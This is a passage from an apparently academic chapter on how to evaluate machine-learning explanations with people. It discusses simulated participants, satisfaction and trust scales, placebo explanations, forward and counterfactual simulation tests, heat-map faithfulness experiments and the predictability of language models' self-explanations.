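Despite the proof, explanations can help these agents, because an agent that has learned from a limited number of examples is far from an ideal reasoner.

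Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting the error in people's ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted in census data. The table gives the accuracy of agents, then of people.

| Explanation | Predicting the output | Predicting the effect of a change | Detecting the data error |
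|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% / 71% | 58% / 49% | 67% / 41% |
| LIME | 100% / 82% | 99% / 69% | 76% / 48% |
| SHAP | No human data | 57% / 41% | 100% / 67% |

Agents and people did best with the same explanation on each task, but the best explanation differed between tasks. SHAP did not help with predicting the effect of a change, but it was the better of the two explanations for finding the data error. With SHAP, agents found the error every time, while people were right in two thirds of cases. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and recommend relying only on large differences between agents.

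*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked the method against an experiment in which professional analysts reviewed online purchases for fraud. It measured performance by the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Neither the analysts nor the agents did significantly better with any of three explanations than with the fraud model's score alone.

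This is weak support because the samples were small, and two inconclusive results will agree even if the method is poor. With the explanation method that gave the agents their best result, they lost 7.1%, against 9.7% without an explanation. The analysts lost 10.0% with the same explanation method, slightly more than the 9.2% they lost without an explanation. On individual purchases, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

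Agents might resemble people more if they made the same mistakes. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while using explanations to predict a model's output. Some students compared each case with ones they remembered, and others looked only at the importance scores and ignored the feature values. The researchers then built simulated users that follow these strategies with fading memories and limited attention. These simulated users matched human decisions better than ordinary machine learning models did, though this has so far been shown only on tables with five features.

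### Language models as stand-in participants

Researchers have to train a new agent for each task, whereas a language model can read a study's instructions and respond as a participant would. In an early trial, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to reproduce most of the conclusions of one study of explanations.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 newer models on adapted versions of five studies to see whether the models' responses ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results. The average score was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three items score at least 0.5.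 Kenny and colleagues found the rankings most reliable when the explanations were of quite different kinds and had very different effects on people, which is when a researcher least needs a simulation.

Language models did badly at imitating how much people rely on AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used a study in which people saw the start of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best language model's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, far from the strongest available, but larger models may not solve the problem. In *HumanStudy-Bench*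 (2026), which covers 12 studies of human behavior, greater size did not reliably improve agreement with people.

Some simulations measure opinions instead of behavior. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rate explanations in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.693. Such ratings may help predict which explanations people will like, but not which will improve their decisions.

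False positives are a particular danger. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) cites a replication of 156 experiments, mostly in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulation with that flaw would make many useless explanations look helpful.

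Hullman and colleagues consider simulated participants suitable for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which design to test on people. To draw conclusions about people, they recommend combining simulated responses with human ones. The researcher collects both kinds for some cases, measures how far the simulation is off, and corrects the overall estimate. Suppose an explanation improves simulated participants' accuracy by 10 points overall, but in the cases with both kinds of response, the simulated gain is 7 points larger than the human one. The corrected estimate is then 3 points. The more closely the simulated responses follow the human ones, the fewer human participants the researcher needs for a given precision.

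## Asking users to rate an explanation

The easiest way to test an explanation with people is to ask them what they think of it. A questionnaire takes minutes, works for any kind of explanation and needs no correct answers to compare with. The responses can show that the wording confuses people, or that nobody would bother to open the explanation. But ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions, because several things besides usefulness can raise them.

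### Scales, choices and interviews

A rating scale is a set of statements that users agree or disagree with, usually on five or seven points. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduces one for satisfaction with explanations. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) gives a revised version with seven statements and a trust scale with eight.

| What the scale measures | Sample statement |
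|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail." |
| Perceived usefulness (part of the satisfaction scale) | "This explanation of how the [tool] works is useful to my goals." |
| Trust | "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." |
| Trust, scored in reverse | "I am wary of the [tool]." |

Hoffman and colleagues chose the statements for their satisfaction scale by asking 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each candidate was essential, useful or unnecessary. The statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" confused many of them, and the team dropped it. It was the only statement for which agreement was a bad sign. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with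 so few people it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also very bad, with irrelevant details and false statements, so the scale may not be able to tell a useful explanation from one that is merely well written.

Satisfaction here means how well users *feel* they understand the system, which can differ from how well they do on a test. Trust scores are even harder to interpret. On the trust scale, users rate how much they agree that they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". A radiologist who knows that half of a network's flags are false alarms should disagree, and a good explanation might make them disagree more strongly.

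In a forced choice, users see two explanations of the same output and pick the better one. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, and it suits small differences, such as two wordings of the same counterfactual. But both explanations may be useless, so it helps to offer "neither" as an answer. Choices are also informative when no answer is objectively correct. For personal and moral advice, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose among AI advisors whose decisions and reasons match their own to different degrees.

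Interviews are the best of the three methods for finding out why an explanation fails. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) describes interviews about two financial systems, one for approving credit and one for detecting fraud. Both systems showed a score and the features that contributed most to it. The fraud staff said this was not enough, because they had to combine the features into a plausible story of how someone had committed fraud. Nobody working on credit mentioned this need. The designers could have learned from a satisfaction score that the fraud staff were less happy, but not what to build for them.

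Interviews can also show why people use a system they have a low opinion of. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

Interview results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill and take a long time to analyze. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) add that users who don't understand a technology may not feel that anything is missing, and so may not ask for more transparency.

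### Placebo explanations

Researchers can test whether ratings depend on an explanation's content by giving some people a placebo explanation, which has no informative content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people will accept an uninformative reason for a request if granting it is only a small inconvenience.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried this with chess lessons. They recruited people online and gave them up to ten practice puzzles on two attacking tactics. After a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information to the recommendation. The third group saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks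 the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

Participants then had up to five test puzzles to solve without help. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a two-move solution earned 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48. Finally, participants rated nine statements about their satisfaction with the practice and the agent, and about how much the agent's explanations had helped them.

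| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group (p = 0.024). The ratings did not differ significantly on any of the three measures, and people tended to rate the actionable explanations as slightly less helpful than the placebos. A researcher using only the survey would have found no reason to prefer either kind of explanation. Practice scores alone would have been more misleading, because the placebo group had the highest.

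The study doesn't establish that the explanations were better than nothing, because the actionable group's lead over the group without explanations was not significant. Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to please people more than none, but the placebos didn't. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Only 96 people answered the survey, about 30 in each group, which is too few to rule out moderate differences between the groups' ratings. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes.

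The same team ran a larger follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), in which 189 people learned to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. Some received placebo explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Others received actionable ones, such as that the person in question would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. On a test without help, the actionable group was off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 for people given no explanations and 3.05 for the placebo group. The actionable group again clearly beat the placebo group (p = 0.0025). Its average error was not quite significantly lower than that of the group without explanations, but it earned significantly more in bonuses for accuracy.

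This time the team tested whether ratings were the same, whereas before they had only failed to find a difference. The placebo and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The test was inconclusive for ratings of how much the explanations had helped.

Ratings were more closely related to how well participants did than to which explanation they received. Participants with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39) and found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.32). They saw their errors after each test answer, so those who did well may have rated more generously. But people who learned more from the explanations would also make smaller errors and rightly rate the explanations as more helpful. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

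Other placebo experiments that Shymanski and colleagues summarize had mixed results. In a small study by Eiband and colleagues (2019), placebo explanations raised trust in a food recommendation app as much as real ones did. Liu (2021) found that they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human rather than a machine. Nourani and colleagues (2019) gave people either meaningful or meaningless heat maps and found a difference in their confidence. Perhaps people notice an explanation that looks wrong more easily than one that gives no information.

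### Wording and expectations

Style can change ratings too. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared financial advice written in the style of an online community with advice written in a typical AI style. People rated the community style higher for its message and for safety but thought its source knew less. These differences largely canceled out, so they would not have shown up in a single question about trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier work showing that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

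In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of lay readers to test fluent written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The method that produced the explanations had scored 4 to 5 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. Over five tasks and 2,730 judgments, the explanations never improved the two models' accuracy but did raise their confidence, and a comparison with a placebo text indicated that the mere presence of text caused the increase. Language models often imitate study participants badly, so this result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with people but only weak evidence about what people would do.

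Language models used as judges also tend to prefer longer texts, so Lukassen and colleagues limited each explanation to 200 words. The same precaution makes sense with human raters. If one explanation is three times as long as another, a difference in ratings could be due to length or content. Comparing an explanation with a placebo of the same length helps to separate the two.

People's expectations of a system also affect how they rate it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which users received buttons that supposedly controlled their social media content. The buttons didn't actually control it, but users felt more in control and trusted the system more. In another experiment, how attractive people found a system depended largely on how new they thought it was. Telling participants they are trying a "new, explainable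 version" could therefore raise its ratings before they read any explanations.

### Agreement with what users already believe

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* how someone could exploit this tendency.

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and they unanimously said it should not use race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

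They also built three explanations of this model, each a set of if-then rules that gave the same output as the model in 97% to 99% of cases. This was possible because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. If everyone of one race lived in one zip code, a rule about zip codes would give the same outputs as a rule about race. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement between outputs "fidelity", but even perfect agreement does not make an explanation faithful, because the explanation can still leave out what the model uses.

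Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 88% |

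Judging by their comments, the students mostly based their answers on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. That was sensible given what they had been told, but most of those who saw either of the last two explanations trusted a model they would otherwise have rejected. A bad model with a flattering explanation can therefore get as high a trust rating as a good model.

There were only about ten students per group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The model was also a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show students how it really worked, which they couldn't have done with a deep network. Six other students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, for example of how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

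### Do explanations increase trust in general?

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared is 0.04). Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the paper's own guidelines.

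Even this figure is hard to interpret. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average may not describe any particular system or group of users. Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires, while the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis focused on AI that does not generate text or images, so the result may not apply to chatbots. The paper also gives two very different test statistics for its main result (Z = 17.1 and Z = 7.7).

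A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, either. If the same people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, a good general impression will raise both ratings. More trust also isn't necessarily better. If explanations were judged by how much they increased trust, the most misleading one in the bail experiment would count as the most successful.

### Inconsistent measures

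Studies are hard to combine partly because researchers use the same words for different things. Kim, Maathuis and Sent reviewed 73 papers that compared explanations in studies with users and found 30 different components of what they call a "meaningful" explanation. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether it is sufficient or easy to understand. Seventeen concern the experience of working with the AI system, such as trust or a feeling of control. Only two concern results, namely task performance and the discovery of new insights.

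The 73 papers contained 77 user studies. Of these, 46 measured trust in the system, 31 measured understanding of it and 20 measured performance. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which inflates the first two figures. The review also left out explanations of images, including heat maps, and ended in November 2023.

Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire, that at least one other paper in the sample also used, and researchers often changed the framework. Four papers used the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues. One kept five statements and rated them on seven points instead of five, and another did not specify which statements it used. The other two probably used the scale as intended, with eight statements rated on five points. Kim, Maathuis and Sent count these two as changed as well, but they seem to have mistaken the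 nine-statement form that experts used to judge the scale for the scale itself.

Some papers measured trust with a single question, while others counted how often people agreed with the AI system's recommendations, which is behavior and not an attitude. Five papers used a questionnaire designed for online shops but selected different statements from it. Papers also use different labels for the same data. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports how "subjective trust" relates to following the AI system's advice, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same figures under the name "subjective reliance". Anyone comparing studies should therefore look up the questions participants answered.

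### Using ratings alongside performance

Ratings predict behavior to some extent. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice (r = 0.425) and somewhat more likely to use its explanations (r = 0.26). Trust accounted for 18% of the variation in following advice and 7% in using explanations.

Ratings matter when users can choose whether to open an explanation. Suppose one explanation helps its readers by 10 percentage points but only 20% of users open it, while another helps its readers by 6 points and half of users open it. Averaged across all users, the first gives a gain of 2 points and the second a gain of 3. A design team can treat low ratings as a warning that an effective explanation will go unread, although counting how often people open it is more reliable.

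People may also notice things that don't show in their decisions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. A researcher might have concluded from the ratings alone that participants were safe from the assistant's advice, or from their behavior alone that they hadn't noticed the problem. Together, the two measures show that participants needed help acting on what they knew more than they needed another warning. In another experiment in the paper, which used human advisors, people's estimates of how often each advisor was wrong reflected the advisors' records, but their general ratings of reliability did not.

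Ratings therefore belong beside a measure of performance and can't replace it. Buçinca and colleagues concluded from experiments in 2020 that ratings were a poor predictor of how well people decided with an AI system's help. For the pneumonia heat map, a useful questionnaire would follow these rules:

- **Name the decision.** "The heat map helped me decide whether to report pneumonia" is clearer than "The explanation was useful".
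- **Ask about one thing at a time.** The published trust scale combines "I am confident in the [tool]" with "I feel that it works well". Questions about the heat map should also be separate from questions about the network.
- **Ask for numbers that can be checked.** "Of the last 20 flags, how many do you think were wrong?" has a correct answer.
- **Try out the wording on a few radiologists first,** especially statements scored in reverse. Publish the final wording and any changes to an existing scale.
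- **Don't reveal which version is new** or which one the team built.
- **Wait until people have used the heat map on several X-rays,** including some that the network got wrong.
- **Collect the ratings before showing people their results,** so that a good or bad score can't influence them.

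## Testing whether users can predict the model

A radiologist may find a heat map clear and still be unable to predict which X-rays the pneumonia network will flag. A researcher can test this by showing the radiologist new X-rays and asking what the network will output. If the radiologist has learned something true about the network from the heat maps, these predictions should be more accurate than those of a colleague who never saw the maps. Forward simulation and counterfactual simulation are both based on this idea.

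### The procedure

A forward simulation test has five steps:

1. The researcher takes cases that the model has already processed and divides them into training cases and test cases.
2. The researcher randomly assigns participants to a group with explanations or a control group without them. A third group can receive placebo explanations.
3. In training, everyone sees the same cases and the model's output for each. The explanation group also sees an explanation of each output.
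4. In the test, everyone predicts the model's output for new cases, usually without explanations.
5. The researcher subtracts the control group's accuracy from the explanation group's accuracy. The difference is the gain from the explanations.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the output for an edited version of the case. The control group sees everything except the explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses this version because it is easier to run on a large scale than Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, in which participants make the edit themselves. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) is closer to the original and required participants to "select one attribute and change it as little as possible" to alter the model's output.

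Suppose the test consists of 20 X-rays, and the network flags 10 of them. Someone who guesses will get 10 right on average, or 50%. If the control group averages 12 right (60%) and the explanation group averages 15 (75%), the gain from the explanations is 15 percentage points. Without a control group, a researcher could only compare the 75% with chance, and would credit the explanations with 25 points, even though 10 of those came from the training cases alone.

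One person's score is weak evidence of whether they can predict the network. Someone who guesses on all 20 X-rays has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so in a group of 50 guessers, about one will seem to understand the network. This assumes two possible answers, where guessing is right 50% of the time on average. With four equally likely outputs, that would fall to 25%.

### Two traps

Some explanations reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's explanations, for example, can include an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees one during the test can copy it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations described. Removing the explanations during the test prevents this. In counterfactual simulation, people can keep the explanation because it concerns the original case, and they predict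 the output for an edited one. But if most edits leave the output unchanged, people can do well by repeating the original output, so Hase and Bansal made sure that half of the edits changed it.

The other trap is a task that people can solve by looking at the image. If the network classifies 90% of the test X-rays correctly, a radiologist who reads them perfectly and assumes that the network does too will predict 90% of its answers without knowing anything about it. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test cases so that the network gets only half of them right, which lowers the radiologist's score to 50%. They can also use a task for which people have no useful intuitions.

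### Earlier results with feature attributions

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers compared LIME with three other kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. Each student took a test without explanations and then repeated it with them. This design needs fewer people than one with separate groups, but practice may account for some of the improvement.

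LIME raised users' accuracy on the census data by 11.25 points, from an average of about 71%. Explanations that compared a case with a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, from about 63%. No method clearly helped with the movie reviews, and combining all four did not clearly help in any test. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed moderate gains. Either of the two gains it found could also be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one would have appeared significant even if none of the explanations worked.

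In one failed case, the explanations didn't show how an edit would affect the network's output. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its output after an edit changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary". One explanation gave "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive output, which left open what would happen without it. LIME gave all three words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them wouldn't matter. The output became negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct.

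*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study of heat maps, with 1,150 people recruited online. After screening, the three main experiments included 723 of them. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. They could look back at the training images during the test, because Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

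Each experiment used a different network. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second identified the families of leaves that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The placebo heat maps highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the network. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests for some of the methods.

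| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, but its gain on the leaves was not significant. Saliency, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, had the opposite pattern. SmoothGrad, which averages these sensitivity maps over noisy copies of the image, helped significantly with both the huskies and wolves and the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues concluded from the placebo results that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the placebo group did slightly better than the control group on the leaves.

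The researchers suggest that heat maps failed on the foxes because a map shows which part of an image the network relies on, but not which features of that part matter. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, people can easily guess the rule. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, they still don't know whether the network relies on the ears' shape, size or color. Across the three experiments, heat maps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. This correlation comes from only three tasks, but the same problem could arise with X-rays, because a heat map centered on the lung doesn't show a radiologist which features of the lung affected the network's output.

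### How faithful an explanation needs to be

Colin and colleagues also checked whether an automatic faithfulness score, based on a version of the erasure test, predicted which heat maps helped. Maps with higher scores were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heat-map methods using people's ratings, tests of their understanding and automatic scores. Which method came out best depended on the kind of evaluation.

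Heat-map methods also differ in how sharp and detailed their maps look, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the model and its explanations. Participants saw a chart of a jagged line with 200 points. The researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The rest of the line contained random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A simulated AI system always classified the line by the added feature, and a heat map highlighted part of the line as the reason.

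One group saw the heat map in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature. The maps otherwise looked the same. Each of the 200 participants had 20 training trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The heat map stayed visible during the test, but participants still had to work out whether the line had a peak or a valley there.

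| Share of the heat map in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the team could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations stop helping below some threshold of faithfulness. But at 70%, participants were only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The results are also compatible with a steady decline from 100% to 70%.

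Individual results varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others did little better than guessing. With the shifted maps (70% and 55%), nobody got more than 15 right. Some participants may have struggled with the format. When asked what pattern the system used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heat map and no feature of the line.

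People who predicted the model well could not always describe its rule. Of the 23 people who did best with fully correct maps, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern or mentioned only the heat map. Some may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes under the highlighting with each class without realizing that the peaks and valleys were what mattered. An auditor who has to report what a model relies on should therefore be tested on both predicting the model and describing its rule.

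When the heat maps were fully correct, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their own accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. With the 55% maps, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, although the group barely beat chance. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were poor and a warning was most needed.

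The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show how much even the correct ones helped. It also used one simple rule and one kind of error, whereas a real heat map might be noisy or wrong in a different way for each case.

These results are a reason not to treat a slightly higher faithfulness score as a benefit to users. If two heat-map methods for the pneumonia network scored 0.85 and 0.90 on an erasure test, these experiments would give no reason to expect radiologists to understand the network better with the second. The percentages in the experiment by Baer and colleagues can't be converted into erasure scores, because they measure overlap with a feature whose location the researchers knew, and nobody knows this for a real network.

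Automatic checks are still useful for discarding methods that fail badly, such as those whose maps barely change when the network's parameters are randomized. Researchers should then test the remaining methods with people. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50 in 2021, but that paid for laypeople recruited online, and radiologists would cost far more.

### Language models that explain themselves

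A language model's explanation of its own answer usually contains the answer, so forward simulation on the same question would be pointless. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead used counterfactual simulation, in which people use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model's answer, even though the explanation is false.

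An explanation can also be true but mislead readers about how the model will answer related questions. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered the opposite.

To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using their own general knowledge to fill any gaps. The researchers asked the model only the questions with an implied answer. An explanation's *precision* is the share of these questions that the model answered as people expected. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Its *generality*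 is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions scores higher.

On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision was almost unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation (r = 0.012). Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make its behavior more predictable.

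This experiment had no control group, however, so precision doesn't show whether the explanations helped. People might have predicted many of the answers from the original question and answer alone. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison by asking 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to similar questions with and without its explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy increase amounts to about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

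The result also depended on the follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when they added relevant facts to the original question, but fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote them. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and misled participants when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

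Studies that use AI systems as predictors disagree on whether explanations improve prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a gain, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found one only for weaker predictors, and only when the models had special training.

Newer models write long reasoning before they answer, and many people read it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in the reasoning affect later ones. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Eighty people then saw four of the earlier sentences and chose the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, when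 guessing would have been right 25% of the time. On the questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

In one example, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the same distance had no effect, presumably because the distance was also in the original problem. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote next. Most readers would probably have traced the 60 meters to the earlier sentence about distance. The experiment shows that people misjudge how one sentence leads to another, but not that they would fail to predict the model's final answers, which were all correct.

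Most of this work uses questions with a few fixed answers. Free text is harder to test, because two people who understand a model equally well would still predict different wording. Chen and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's real output among several fakes and asking them to pick it out. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended the fixed-answer method to free text in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). They found that explanations made a model's news summaries more predictable but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. They think the method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. An explanation can give a general rule for what to include in a summary, but a fact about one drug reveals little about the model's answers on another.

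### Does anyone need to predict a model?

One objection to these tests is that users don't need to predict the model's output in their work. Radiologists, for example, diagnose patients with the network's output already on their screen. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, warns that results on prediction tasks can differ from results on real decisions.

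The usual argument for testing prediction is that people have to be able to anticipate a model's behavior to know when to distrust it. Chen and colleagues argue that an accurate picture of what a model can and cannot do protects users from trusting it too much. Baer and colleagues call prediction a minimal requirement because they think explanations that can't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

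This reply is convincing when the explanation is supposed to reveal a model's weaknesses, such as flagging any X-ray that shows a technician's metal token. But radiologists also need their medical knowledge to tell which flags are wrong.

But users don't always need to be able to predict the model, so "minimal requirement" is too strong. A heat map that points out an overlooked shadow can improve a diagnosis even if the radiologist learns nothing about the network. A poor result in forward simulation is good evidence against a heat map meant to show when the network is unreliable, but weak evidence against one meant to point out shadows.

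For some users, predicting the model is close to their real task. A developer who is deciding whether to release the network at another hospital has to predict how it will behave there. The customer in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case needed to know which changes to her data would have led to a different result, and counterfactual simulation tests this. For such users, the test cases should come from the situation they face, such as X-rays from the new hospital or realistic changes to a customer's data, because Hong and Roth's results show that an explanation that helps with one kind of change may be useless for another.

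## Checking whether users overestimate their understanding

A radiologist who knows they can't predict the pneumonia network's output will treat it with care. Another radiologist with the same score on a prediction test may feel sure they understand the network, and so see no reason to check its output or ask for a better explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people how well they think they understand the network and compare their answers with their test scores. Psychologists developed this comparison by studying conversation, where people can wrongly believe that they have understood someone or been understood.

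### Speakers and listeners

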